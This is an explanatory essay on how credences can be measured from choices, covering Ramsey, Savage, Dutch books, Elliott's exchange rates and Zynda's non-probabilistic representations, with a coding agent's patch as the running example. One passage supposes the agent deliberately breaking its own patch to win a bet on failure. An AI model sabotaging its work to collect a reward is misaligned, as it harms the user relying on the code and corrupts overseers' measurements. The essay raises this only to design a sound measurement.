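# Can an AI system's choices reveal how confident it is in numbers?

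## What does it mean to read confidence from choices?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they do not know what their options will lead to. The standard account explains a choice by how confident the agent is that the world is one way or another and how much it wants each possible outcome. Philosophers call an agent's degree of confidence that something is true its credence, and usually put it between 0 and 1. Credence can't be observed directly, but agents with different credences tend to behave differently. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out a way to infer an agent's credences from its choices.

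That inference now matters for artificial intelligence too. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, will give a number when someone asks how likely something is. This number is its stated probability. The model generates it as it generates any other text, so it may be unconnected to whatever governs the model's decisions. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software for a user) could say it is 90 per cent confident in a piece of code and then refuse to release it without another round of tests. It could also express many doubts about the code and release it at once. The agent's actions have consequences for the user, which is a good reason to examine its choices as well as its answers.

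The same doubt arises about people. Elliott (2024) points out in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* that some theorists take credences to be explicit judgements of probability, or the strength of a feeling of conviction. He thinks of them as implicit attitudes, which can play a role in a person's mind even when the person has no ready access to them. On his view, a sincere report of one's own credence can be wrong.

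### Three tickets on a patch

Suppose a coding agent has submitted a patch, a small change to a program meant to fix a bug, and automated tests are about to run on it. The patch will pass, partly pass or fail. These three possibilities are called states, which are ways the world could be, and exactly one of them is actual. An event is a set of states, so "the patch does not fail" is the event that contains passing and partly passing. The agent has credence 0.6 that the patch will pass, 0.3 that it will partly pass and 0.1 that it will fail.

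An outcome is what the agent ends up with. An act is an option, described by the outcome it yields in each possible state. Someone now offers the agent a choice among three acts, *f*, *g* and *h*, which work like lottery tickets:

| Act | Patch passes (0.6) | Partly passes (0.3) | Fails (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| *g* | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| *h* | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

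The entries under the three states are utilities, numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, everything considered. The last column gives expected utility, the value of an act once the agent has allowed for its uncertainty. To find it, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add the products. For *g* the sum is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6. In general, with *p* for the probability of a state *s* and *u* for utility,

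EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)), summed over all the states.

An agent that ranks acts by expected utility will be indifferent between *f* and *g* and will prefer both to *h*. An observer sees only this preference ordering, not the 0.6 and the 0.3 behind it. But if the observer knows the utilities and assumes that the agent ranks by expected utility, they can infer the ratio of those two numbers from the agent's indifference between *f* and *g*. The prize on *g* is twice the prize on *f*, and this exactly offsets the agent's lower confidence of winning it, so the agent must be twice as confident that the patch will pass as that it will partly pass.

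Even the preference ordering has to be inferred from choices. An agent that picks *f* over *g* once may prefer *f*, but it may also be indifferent and have picked at random, or have misread the offer. A complete ordering also covers many pairs of acts that no real agent will ever face. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore distinguishes an agent's disposition to choose one thing over another from how it ranks the two given its current beliefs and desires. The methods for extracting credences start from the ranking. Behaviour is usually good evidence of the ranking, but inferring one from the other can go wrong, as the betting examples below show.

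### What the numbers could mean

A credence of 0.6 stands for something that is not itself a number, just as a mass of 2 kilograms does. Because 2 kilograms and 4.4 pounds describe the same lump of iron, some features of the number reflect the iron and others reflect the choice of unit. It is useful to know which are which in any measurement, and the usual vocabulary for this comes from the psychologist Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946).

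On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness gives talc 1, gypsum 2 and diamond 10, but giving diamond 50 would preserve the same order. On an interval scale, comparisons of differences also carry information. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, and the two steps are equal in either unit. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is not twice 50, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on these scales, because people chose where to put zero on each. On a ratio scale, zero is fixed and ratios carry information too. Length is the standard example, since a plank four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches.

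Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and others argued that utility is only ordinal. Someone who takes tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals an order, they said, and any numbers in that order will do. If they were right, expected utility would be useless as a guide to choice. In the patch example, the utilities in the table are 0, 1, 2 and 5. Replacing them with 0, 1, 2 and 10 keeps the same order but raises the expected utility of *h* to 1.0, which moves it from last place to first. An interval scale is enough to prevent this. For example, tripling every utility and adding 7 gives the three acts expected utilities of 8.8, 8.8 and 8.5, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

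The same question arises for credence. If 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are replaced with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the states keep the same order of likelihood, but *f* is now worth 0.5 and *g* is worth 0.8, so an agent with these credences is no longer indifferent between them. Anyone who calculates expected utilities therefore relies on more than the order of the credences. Elliott remarks that if credence functions with the same order always had the same meaning, many theories of rational belief and decision would need revision. For a long time, the most popular proposal was to get this extra information from the price of a bet.

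### Confidence as a betting price

The betting account goes back to Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If a ticket pays £1 when the patch passes and nothing otherwise, an agent with credence 0.6 in passing expects an average payoff of 0.6 × £1 + 0.4 × £0 = £0.60. If the agent cares only about money, it will buy the ticket at any price below 60 pence, sell it at any price above, and be indifferent at 60. An observer who doesn't know the agent's credence can work backwards by offering the ticket at various prices, finding the one at which the agent is indifferent, and calling that price the agent's credence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this procedure to weighing an object against copies of a standard kilogram, with the £1 stake as the unit. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, define the betting rate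 more generally as the price of a bet divided by its stake, when the agent would take either side at that price. They add that de Finetti wavered over whether credence is the betting rate or a separate thing that the rate measures.

Betting prices also seemed to explain why credences should obey the laws of probability. A credence function is any assignment of numbers to events meant to represent credences. A probability function is a credence function that is never negative, gives the certain event 1, and adds over mutually exclusive events. Suppose the agent prices "passes" at £0.60 and "partly passes" at £0.30, but "does not fail" at £0.80 instead of the £0.90 that adding requires. A trader can sell the agent the first two tickets for £0.90 and buy the third from it for £0.80. If the patch passes or partly passes, the agent collects £1 and pays out £1. If the patch fails, no one pays anything.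 Either way, the agent loses 10 pence. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and an agent that prices bets by their expected payoff is open to one whenever its credences break the laws of probability.

All of this assumes that money's value to the agent is proportional to its amount, which isn't true for most people. Daniel Bernoulli observed in the eighteenth century that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. He suggested that the utility of a sum grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling of a fortune adds the same utility. If the coding agent has a fortune of £1 and Bernoulli's utilities, and its credence in passing is still 0.6, the most it will pay for the £1 ticket is about 47 pence. At that price, the expected gain in utility equals the expected loss. An observer who equates price with credence would put the agent's credence at 0.47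 instead of 0.6.

Smaller stakes reduce the error when utility changes smoothly with money, but utility doesn't always change smoothly. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a traveller who has £1.50 and needs £1.70 for the bus. A stranger offers to take the £1.50 and toss a coin, paying £1.70 on heads and nothing on tails. The average payoff is only 85 pence, yet the traveller may sensibly accept, because £1.50 won't buy a ticket and the alternative is a long walk in the rain. An AI system's choices are harder to interpret, because an observer can easily see why a person needs the bus fare but may not know what money or points are worth to a language model, if anything.

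The other simple failure is that a bet can change the event it is about, or the person's confidence in that event. Someone may be confident that they will buy no bets today, but they would be foolish to pay anything for a bet on that, because buying it would make them lose. Rabinowicz and Eriksson discuss a person who fully expects to fall asleep tonight but might lie awake trying if money were riding on it. In other cases, the offer itself is evidence. If a bookmaker who may know more than the customer offers a bet on the patch, the offer alone makes a sensible customer less sure that the patch will pass. The price then reflects the customer's credence after the offer, but the aim was to measure their credence before it. Ramsey had already noticed this problem, and compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge that disturbs the field.

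Rabinowicz and Eriksson conclude that the acceptable price of a bet is limited, roughly, by the agent's credence that the event would occur if the agent made the bet, supposing it is offered the bet. This equals the agent's plain credence in the event only when neither the offer nor the bet interferes.

The three tickets on the patch would have this problem if the agent could still edit its code. Act *h* pays 5 if the patch fails. The agent could take *h*, break its own work and collect the 5 for certain. An observer might then conclude that the agent never had much confidence in the patch, when it was fairly confident before the offer. So the agent must not be able to edit the patch, and whoever offers the tickets must not appear to know the result.

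### What "unique" leaves out

Ramsey avoided the trouble with money by leaving money out and working out utilities and credences together from a single preference ordering. Leonard Savage did the same by another route in 1954. Their results are representation theorems, which prove that if a preference ordering meets certain conditions, some credence function and some utility function describe it under a given rule. Ramsey's and Savage's theorems are famous for delivering a unique probability function, but it is unique only among *probability* functions and only *under the rule of expected utility*. The mathematician assumes both restrictions at the start, and *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* stresses that the function is not unique once other credence functions and other rules are allowed. The philosopher Lyle Zynda made this difficulty prominent in *Representation Theorems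 and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), where he observed that preferences that fit a probability function also fit credences that break the laws of probability, "unless the expected utility framework is simply assumed". Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, adds that nothing in such a theorem shows that the function built from the preferences must match the agent's actual credences. However many tickets the coding agent chooses among, an observer can arrive at 0.6 only after deciding on other grounds what kind of function to look for and what rule the agent uses to turn confidence into choice.

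## How do choices yield a number if expected utility is assumed?

Suppose the observer assumes that the coding agent ranks acts by expected utility and that its credences form a probability function, and wants to find out which credences and utilities it has. Every choice depends on both. If the agent is keen on a ticket that wins a prize when the patch passes, it may be confident in the patch, or it may just want the prize very much. The observer has to hold one fixed while measuring the other. Savage worked out the probabilities first and used them to measure utility, while Ramsey measured utility first. Ramsey's derivation is older, but according to Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014), the modern theory descends from Savage, who gave the first rigorous derivation of both quantities together.

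### Savage: probability first

Savage starts with bets that have the same two prizes, one large and one small. One ticket yields the large prize if the patch passes, another yields it if the patch partly passes, and each yields the small prize otherwise. Because the prizes match, only a better chance at the large prize can make one ticket better than the other. If the agent prefers the ticket on passing, Savage concludes that it considers passing more likely than partly passing. Comparing every pair of events this way ranks the events from most to least likely. Savage also requires that the ranking stay the same whichever two prizes the observer uses.

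Savage treated this step as roughly a definition, on which finding one event more likely than another means preferring the bet on it. In a draft paper, *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Elliott instead treats comparisons of confidence as facts about the agent's mind in their own right, and Savage's definition as a claim about how those facts appear in choice. The mathematics that follows is the same on both views.

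To turn an ordering of events by likelihood into numbers, Savage divides the world into many equally likely parts and counts them. Imagine a raffle with one winner and 1,000 tickets that the agent considers equally likely to win. Suppose the agent thinks the patch is at least as likely to pass as someone holding 600 tickets is to win, but less likely than someone holding 601. Its credence that the patch will pass is then at least 0.600 and below 0.601. A raffle with 10,000 tickets would add another decimal place, and if the parts can be as small as the observer likes, only one number fits.

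Counting parts makes sense only if likelihoods can be added, which another of Savage's conditions ensures. Under this condition, when two acts yield the same outcome in some state, that outcome doesn't affect which act the agent prefers. Suppose *G* is an event that excludes both *E* and *F*. If the agent would rather bet on *E* than on *F*, it would also rather bet on "*E* or *G*" than on "*F* or *G*", because the two new bets pay the same if *G* occurs.

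The small parts come from Savage's sixth postulate, P6. In the version for events, if the agent finds an event *B* less likely than another event *C*, it must be possible to divide all the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that "*B* or this event" is still less likely than *C*. The full version extends this to acts, so changing an act's outcome on any one of the small events should not reverse a strict preference. To defend the postulate, Savage asks readers of *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) to imagine tossing a coin *n* times, which can produce 2ⁿ sequences of heads and tails. He thinks anyone who would rather bet on *C* than on *B* could choose a coin, which need not be fair, and an *n* large enough that they would still prefer *C* after any one sequence was added to *B*. He then proves that the states can be divided into any number of equally likely events, which de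 Finetti and the mathematician Bernard Koopman had assumed.

The observer measures utility last, assigning 1 to the large prize and 0 to the small prize. If the agent is indifferent between a third outcome and a ticket that yields the large prize with probability 0.7 and the small prize otherwise, the third outcome has utility 0.7. These utilities form an interval scale because the observer chose which outcomes to set at 0 and 1.

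The drawback of P6 is that it requires infinitely many states. The patch has three states, and failing is the least likely. The impossible event, which contains no states, is less likely than failing, so P6 requires a division of the states into events that are each less likely than failing. No such division exists, because any event that contains a state is at least as likely as failing. Adding ten coin tosses raises the number of states to 3 × 1,024 = 3,072, but one of those is again the least likely (or ties for it), so the same argument applies, as it does for any finite number of tosses.

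The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought this demanded too much. In *The Measurement of Belief* (1974), he separates axioms of rationality from axioms that require something of the agent's environment, and puts P6 in the second group. His example is a patient deciding whether to have major surgery. The patient isn't irrational for failing to consider long sequences of coin tosses, and Suppes doubts that considering them would help. His objection seems right if P6 is meant as a standard of rationality. It matters less if the aim is measurement, because an observer can supply the coin, though the agent then needs opinions about the coin and the patch together.

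### Ramsey: utility first

Ramsey needs only one event to begin with, an event *H* that the agent finds as likely as not. The observer can identify *H* without knowing any of the agent's credences, by offering it a choice between "large prize if *H*, small prize if not" and "small prize if *H*, large prize if not". The agent will take the first if it finds *H* more likely than not, and the second if it finds *H* less likely than not. If it is indifferent, it finds *H* as likely as not.

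*H* must be what Ramsey called ethically neutral, meaning that the agent doesn't care about it for its own sake. "The patch passes" would be a bad choice of *H* for an agent that wants its patches to pass, because it would rather win the prize with a working patch than with a broken one. The result of a coin toss is a safer choice. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* describes Ramsey's theorem as somewhat incomplete, so what follows is more Ramsey's method of measurement than a finished proof.

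The next job is to make a ruler for utility. Take four outcomes *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and suppose the agent is indifferent between "*w* if *H*, *z* if not" and "*x* if *H*, *y* if not". Each outcome has probability ½, so

½*u*(*w*) + ½*u*(*z*) = ½*u*(*x*) + ½*u*(*y*).

Cancelling the halves and rearranging, as MacBride and Marion (2019) do in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, gives *u*(*w*) − *u*(*x*) = *u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*). The step in utility from *x* up to *w* is therefore as large as the step from *z* up to *y*. With enough indifferences of this kind, the observer can identify outcomes that are equally spaced in utility.

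The ruler then measures credence in any other event *E*. Offer a ticket that yields a better prize if *E* occurs and a worse prize if it doesn't, and find the outcome that the agent considers exactly as good as the ticket. This is the ticket's sure equivalent. Then

credence in *E* = (*u*(sure equivalent) − *u*(worse prize)) / (*u*(better prize) − *u*(worse prize)).

If the better prize has utility 10, the worse prize 0 and the sure equivalent 6, the credence is 6/10. This result doesn't depend on the utility scale's zero or unit. For example, tripling every utility and adding 7 gives (25 − 7)/(37 − 7), which is still 0.6.

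Ramsey's formula is the old betting rate with utility in place of money, which corrects the error that money introduced. Suppose an agent has a total fortune of £1, Bernoulli's logarithmic utilities and credence 0.6 that the patch passes. It would pay at most about 47 pence for the £1 ticket. At that price, it would end up with £1.53 if the patch passes and £0.53 if not, and it finds this gamble as good as keeping its £1. The utilities of £1.53, £0.53 and £1 are 0.425, −0.635 and 0, so the formula gives (0 + 0.635)/(0.425 + 0.635), or about 0.60, whereas using the price alone would give 0.47.

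Ramsey's derivation still makes two assumptions. The first is that every ticket has a sure equivalent, which requires a rich supply of outcomes, whereas Savage needed a rich supply of states. The second is that the agent's credence that *E* won't occur equals 1 minus its credence that *E* will. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* avoids both assumptions by comparing two events directly. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays 1 unit of utility if *E* occurs and a ticket that pays 3 units if it doesn't, and both tickets otherwise pay nothing. The agent then values one unit on *E* as much as three units on its opposite, so it must be three times as confident in *E*. Elliott calls such ratios exchange rates. In the patch example, the indifference between *f* and *g* gave an exchange rate of two units for one.

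### When the order of events is enough

Savage's postulates, mainly P6, guarantee that the order of events fixes the probabilities. Having infinitely many states is not enough, since some orders over infinitely many states fit more than one probability function. It is also not necessary, since Elliott's draft gives two examples of orders over four states that fit only one.

In one example, the agent considers *s*₁ exactly as likely as *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄ together, and considers those three equally likely. So *s*₁ must have probability 1/2, and the other three must have probability 1/6 each.

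In the other, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄ are again equally likely, but *s*₁ is exactly as likely as any two of them together. These four states cannot be divided into equally likely groups, but the observer can still count in units of *s*₂. *s*₁ is worth two units and the others one each, which makes five in all, so the probabilities are 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The observer can also get this result by imagining copies of events. Five copies of *s*₁ come to ten units, and so do two copies of the whole set of states, so *s*₁ has probability 2/5.

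Suppes and Zanotti (1976), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence of a Unique Measure*, built a theorem on copies like these. They treat an event as a quantity that equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Five copies of *s*₁ are then a quantity that equals 5 if *s*₁ is actual and 0 otherwise, while two copies of the whole set equal 2 whatever happens. Suppose the agent can rank all such quantities by how large it expects them to be, and suppose its ranking meets these conditions:

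- The ranking is complete and transitive.
- No quantity ranks below the one that is always 0.
- The quantity that is always 1 ranks above the one that is always 0.
- Adding the same quantity to both sides of a comparison never changes the result.
- No difference is so small that enough copies of it would fail to outweigh any given quantity.

By the theorem, if these conditions hold, each quantity can be given a number for its expected size, and the number for a sum of quantities is the sum of their numbers. The numbers are unique once the unit is chosen. Choosing the unit so that the quantity that always equals 1 has expected size 1 gives a probability function on the events. The conditions have the same form as those for measuring length by laying copies of a rod end to end.

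The useful result for the observer is that an order of events alone fits exactly one probability function if and only if it can be extended in exactly one way to a ranking of these quantities that meets the conditions. Suppes and Zanotti required only that some extension exist, which *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* shows is too weak. If there are two states and the agent finds one more likely, many extensions exist, and the order fits 0.6 and 0.4 as well as 0.9 and 0.1. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved in 1959 that some orders of finitely many events fit no probability function, even though they meet the basic conditions for comparing likelihoods.

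### Why the patch needs different prizes

In the patch example, the order of events far from determines the credences. The credences 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 put the events in this order, from most to least likely: the certain event, "does not fail", "passes or fails", "passes", "does not pass", "partly passes", "fails", and the impossible event. The credences 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give the same order. So does any probability function that gives passing more than a half, partly passing more than failing, and failing more than zero. An agent with credence 0.51 in passing could therefore make the same choices on every same-prize bet about this patch as an agent with credence 0.98.

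Tickets *f* and *g* distinguish these agents because the tickets' prizes differ. An agent is indifferent between the tickets only if its credence in passing is twice its credence in partly passing. This rules out credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in passing, partly passing and failing, which would make *f* worth 0.7 and *g* only 0.4. If the agent also finds 1 unit on partly passing as good as 3 units on failing, its credences are in the proportions 6 to 3 to 1, and since they add to 1, they must be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The observer can check this result by testing whether the agent finds 1 unit on passing as good as 6 on failing. If it doesn't, no probability function fits the agent's choices at these utilities.

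Elliott's theorem generalizes this reasoning to finitely many states and outcomes. It starts from how the agent ranks acts by preference and events by confidence. It assumes that the agent prefers a bet on the more likely event, that some event is as likely as not, and that the outcomes are equally spaced in utility. The agent's exchange rates must also be consistent with one another. One state with some likelihood must serve as a reference state, so that one step of utility in any other such state trades exactly for a whole number of steps in the reference state. If these conditions hold, along with a few standard ones, such as never preferring an act that is worse in some possible state and better in none, then exactly one probability function fits the preferences, and it also fits the confidence rankings.

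What matters is that the theorem covers agents whose comparisons of confidence fit more than one probability function. Elliott compares three sets of credences over three states, all of which put the events in the same order:

| Credences in *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ | Prize on *s*₃ that matches 1 on *s*₁ | Prize on *s*₃ that matches 1 on *s*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4/8, 3/8, 1/8 | 4 | 3 |
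| 5/10, 4/10, 1/10 | 5 | 4 |

The agents in the three rows would agree about which of any two events is more likely, and they would make the same choices between same-prize bets. But their preferences would differ between a prize of 1 on *s*₁ and a prize of 4 on *s*₃. The top-row agent would take the 4, the middle-row agent would be indifferent, and the bottom-row agent would take the 1. Elliott concludes that the ratios between these credences contain information that a ranking of events by likelihood doesn't.

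The draft also loosens one of the observer's initial restrictions by allowing any credence function. It keeps the rule of multiplying and adding, and requires that an act have the same value however finely someone describes the events. A ticket that pays 1 if the patch doesn't fail is the same act as a ticket that pays 1 if it passes and 1 if it partly passes, so the credence in "doesn't fail" must equal the sum of the credences in "passes" and "partly passes". Additivity therefore follows from the rule, and non-additive credences can fit the same choices only under a different rule. The unit is still a convention, and so is the sign, because flipping the sign of utility can undo a flip in the sign of the credences. Credences of 60, 30 and 10 would describe the agent as well as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. So credence has a ratio scale here, provided that the agent really does multiply and add.

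### Could comparisons of confidence be enough after all?

Many theorists have hoped to get the ratios from comparisons of confidence alone. On their view, called comparativism, the basic facts are of the form "the agent is more confident in *E* than in *F*", and the numbers are a convenient summary of them. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* traces the idea from de Finetti and Koopman to recent work by Stefánsson and Konek. The patch seems to conflict with this view. If confidence consists only in how an agent ranks events, an agent with credences 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the same confidence as one with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, yet only one of them is indifferent between *f* and *g*.

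Comparativists can reply that the list of events was too short, since an agent with opinions about a patch usually has opinions about other things too. If the list also includes the outcomes of a raffle with ten equally likely tickets, the agent with credence 0.6 finds the patch passing as likely as a win for one of the first six tickets, while the agent with credence 0.7 finds it as likely as a win for one of the first seven. Their orderings therefore differ, even without any mention of prizes. Comparativists can also define "twice as confident" in their own terms. The agent is twice as confident in *E* as in *F* if it finds *E* exactly as likely as a combination of two mutually exclusive events, each as likely as *F*.

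Suppes and Zanotti get ratios in a different way, by comparing expected scores. In one of their examples, Smith is choosing between two places for a weekend away. He gives each place one point for sunny weather and one for warm weather, and asks which place he expects to score higher. Suppes and Zanotti insist that this is a matter of belief, because Smith can answer it no matter how much he prefers sun to warmth. The coding agent could likewise compare a score of 1 for passing with a score of 2 for partly passing. If it expects the two scores to be equal, it is twice as confident in passing as in partly passing, and this ratio doesn't depend on its utilities.

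A more modest proposal adds conditional comparisons, such as "more confident in *E* given *F* than in *G* given *K*". This works for some agents, such as one with credences 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The agent's ranking of events by confidence already shows that *s*₁ is exactly as likely as the other two states together, so its credence is ½. The agent is also as confident in *s*₂, given that *s*₁ isn't actual, as it is that *s*₂ won't be actual. If *x* is the credence in *s*₂, then *x*/½ = 1 − *x*, so *x* is 1/3. But the credences in the middle and bottom rows of the table differ in their ratios even though they agree on every conditional comparison too.

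Elliott accepts that a richer set of comparisons could fix the ratios, but he objects that comparativists need some independent reason to think that every agent with meaningful ratios has such a set. He argues that adding the comparisons only to explain the ratios is unnecessary, because exchange rates already explain them. He compares credence with density. We can show that one plank is three times as long as another by laying three copies of the shorter one end to end. But three copies of a piece of wood are no denser than one, so we need mass and volume to make sense of "three times as dense". He thinks credence may similarly get its ratios from its role alongside utility in choice.

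The comparativist reply is strong for agents that readily compare patches with raffle tickets, as most people can. But Elliott's theorem proves that a different kind of agent is possible, though he says his conditions are not meant to describe real agents or tell them how to be rational. An observer can put off the question of which facts are basic, but to recover the agent's ratios, the observer needs either a richer set of events or prizes of different sizes with known utilities.

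### How close do finitely many choices come?

No observer can offer infinitely many tickets, but a few well-chosen ones can narrow the range a credence could lie in. If the utilities are right, the agent's ranking of *f*, *g* and *h* shows that passing has twice the credence of partly passing. It also shows that passing has more than five times the credence of failing, because the agent prefers *f* to *h*, which pays 5 if the patch fails. If passing had exactly five times the credence of failing, the credences in passing, partly passing and failing would be in the proportions 10 to 5 to 2, and passing would have 10/17, or about 0.588. If failing had no credence, passing would have 2/3, or about 0.667. The credence in passing is therefore between 0.588 and 0.667. If the observer then offers a ticket that pays 7 on failing and the agent prefers it to *f*, the upper limit falls to 14/23, or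 about 0.609.

This calculation assumes that the agent is exactly indifferent between *f* and *g*, which is hard to observe. Strict preferences are safer to rely on. Say the agent prefers *f* to a ticket that pays 1.9 on partly passing, but prefers a ticket that pays 2.1 to *f*. Together with the choices involving 5 and 7 on failing, this puts its credence in passing between 0.579 and 0.618. More offers would narrow the range, but no finite number of strict preferences would narrow it to a single number, because if one set of credences satisfies them all, so will a slightly different set. Exact numbers like those in Elliott's table depend on exact indifferences.

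The search is quicker with a set of equally likely outcomes, such as the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses of a coin that the agent considers fair. The observer first asks whether the agent would rather bet on the patch passing or on a given half of the sequences. If it chooses the patch, the next bet covers three quarters of the sequences, and if not, one quarter. The next change is an eighth, and so on. Each choice halves the range in which the agent's probability could lie, so ten choices narrow that range to less than 0.001.

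Checking whether any probability function fits the agent's comparisons takes much more work. Ten states make 1,024 events and 523,776 pairs of events to compare. Checking pairs alone isn't enough, because the conditions that guarantee a probability function in the finite case involve longer lists of events as the number of events grows. In unpublished experiments, Suppes found the number of comparisons impressive even at ten states, and he considered 30 to 50 states unmanageable. With known utilities, nine exact exchange rates would fix the credences over ten states, but a check would require more. If the assumed utilities are wrong, the ratios will be wrong too. For example, if the prize on *g* is worth 1.8 instead of 2, the agent's indifference implies a ratio of 1.8.

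There may also be no exact number to find. Savage and Ramsey both assume that the agent ranks every pair of acts. Bradley denies that rationality requires this, because agents often have no settled preference and sometimes do better to wait for more information. He requires at most that an agent be able to fill the gaps later without giving up the preferences it already has. If the coding agent has no preference between *f* and tickets that pay anything from 1.5 to 2.5 on partly passing, more questions won't necessarily narrow the range and might just lead the agent to form new preferences. Suppes proposed describing belief with an upper and a lower probability instead of a single number, which would let the observer report the range.

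## Which other credence functions fit the same choices?

More tickets can narrow the range in which the coding agent's credence could lie, but only if the observer is right that the agent multiplies utilities by probabilities and adds the products. Without that assumption, infinitely many other sets of credences fit every choice the agent could make, and the observer can't use more tickets to distinguish them. Descriptions whose credence functions need not obey the laws of probability are called non-probabilistic representations. The best-known example comes from Zynda's 2000 paper and takes one line of algebra to check.

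### Zynda's construction

Start with an agent whose preferences fit a probability function *p* and a utility function *u* under the expected utility rule. Zynda replaces *p* with a new credence function,

*c*(*E*) = 9*p*(*E*) + 1.

The new scale runs from 1 for the impossible event to 10 for the certain event. The coding agent's credences that the patch will pass (0.6), partly pass (0.3) and fail (0.1) become 6.4, 3.7 and 1.9.

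These numbers break the laws of probability, and not only because they exceed 1. "The patch does not fail" has probability 0.9, so its new credence is 9.1, but 6.4 + 3.7 = 10.1. The sum is too high by 1 because both credences include the added 1, while the credence in the combined event includes it only once. For events that exclude each other, the addition rule is therefore

*c*(*E* or *F*) = *c*(*E*) + *c*(*F*) − 1.

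If the agent multiplied these credences by utilities and added the results, its choices would change. Ticket *f* would be worth 6.4, *g* would be worth 7.4 and *h* would be worth 9.5, so the agent's least favourite ticket would become its favourite. Some tickets would also have two values. A ticket that pays 1 if the patch doesn't fail would be worth 9.1 if the agent treats that as one event, and 10.1 if it treats it as two.

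Zynda's construction avoids both problems by changing the rule for valuing acts. For each state, multiply the outcome's utility by the credence as before, but then subtract the utility once:

*V*(*f*) = Σ [*c*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)) − *u*(*f*(*s*))], summed over all the states.

Ticket *f* is now worth 6.4 × 1 − 1 = 5.4, *g* is worth 3.7 × 2 − 2 = 5.4, and *h* is worth 1.9 × 5 − 5 = 4.5. The agent is again indifferent between *f* and *g* and prefers both to *h*. To see that the same holds for every act, put 9*p*(*s*) + 1 in place of *c*(*s*):

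*V*(*f*) = Σ [(9*p*(*s*) + 1) · *u*(*f*(*s*)) − *u*(*f*(*s*))] = 9 Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)) = 9 · EU(*f*).

Each act is worth nine times its expected utility, so the acts stay in the same order. Any positive multiplier could replace the 9, and any constant could replace the 1, provided that the rule subtracts that constant times the utility.

Ramsey's and Savage's methods can't detect the difference. Suppose an observer following Ramsey offers a ticket with utility 10 if the patch passes and 0 otherwise. By Zynda's rule, the ticket is worth 6.4 × 10 − 10 = 54. A sure outcome of utility 6 is also worth 10 × 6 − 6 = 54, because the certain event has credence 10. The sure equivalent therefore has utility 6, and Ramsey's formula gives 0.6. An observer following Savage will find that the agent considers the patch passing as likely as winning a raffle with 600 of the 1,000 tickets. This is also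 true on the new scale, where both events have credence 6.4.

The agent isn't open to a Dutch book either, even though its credences break the laws of probability. Suppose it values every penny equally and considers paying 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the patch passes. It has credence 6.4 that it would gain 40 pence and credence 4.6 that it would lose 60 pence. By Zynda's rule, the purchase is worth 5.4 × 0.40 − 3.6 × 0.60 = 0, so the agent is still indifferent at 60 pence. A Dutch book requires *prices* that don't add up, but this agent prices "partly passes" at 30 pence and "does not fail" at 90 pence, which is the sum of its prices for "passes" and "partly passes".

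Zynda uses the example against a common argument for probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability. According to that argument, a rational agent's preferences meet the conditions of a representation theorem, so a probability function describes them, and therefore the agent's credences obey the laws of probability. The last step doesn't follow, since 9*p* + 1 describes the same preferences. Zynda thinks a defender of the argument could stop treating the numbers as a quantity in the agent's mind, or keep only the order of the credences. Otherwise the defender needs another reason, such as simplicity, to show that the probability function is the one true description. The usual rule is simpler than Zynda's, which has an extra term, but the agent's choices don't show that its mind works in the simplest way.

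### Stretching the scale and bending it

In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott discusses Zynda's example alongside two other constructions, one that changes less and one that changes much more. The latter suggests that the trick doesn't depend on small adjustments to ordinary addition.

The milder one multiplies every probability by 10, so the agent's credences in the three states are 6, 3 and 1. These credences are still additive, since "does not fail" has credence 6 + 3 = 9. The expected utility rule needs no change, and every act has ten times its previous expected utility.

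The more drastic one raises 10 to the power of the probability, so *c*(*E*) = 10^*p*(*E*). The credences in passing, partly passing and failing are now about 3.98, 2.00 and 1.26. Adding exponents is the same as multiplying powers, so for exclusive events

*c*(*E* or *F*) = *c*(*E*) × *c*(*F*).

The credence that the patch doesn't fail is 3.98 × 2.00, or about 7.94, which is 10 to the power 0.9, as it should be. The matching rule turns multiplication into powers and addition into multiplication. Raise the credence in each state to the power of the utility received there, and multiply the results:

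*V*(*f*) = Π *c*(*s*)^*u*(*f*(*s*)), multiplied over all the states.

Any number to the power 0 is 1, so states in which a ticket pays nothing leave the product alone. Ticket *f* is worth 3.98 to the power 1, or 3.98. Ticket *g* is worth 2.00 squared, also about 3.98, and *h* is worth 1.26 to the power 5, or about 3.16. The proof is again short, because

Π (10^*p*(*s*))^*u*(*f*(*s*)) = 10^(Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*))) = 10^EU(*f*).

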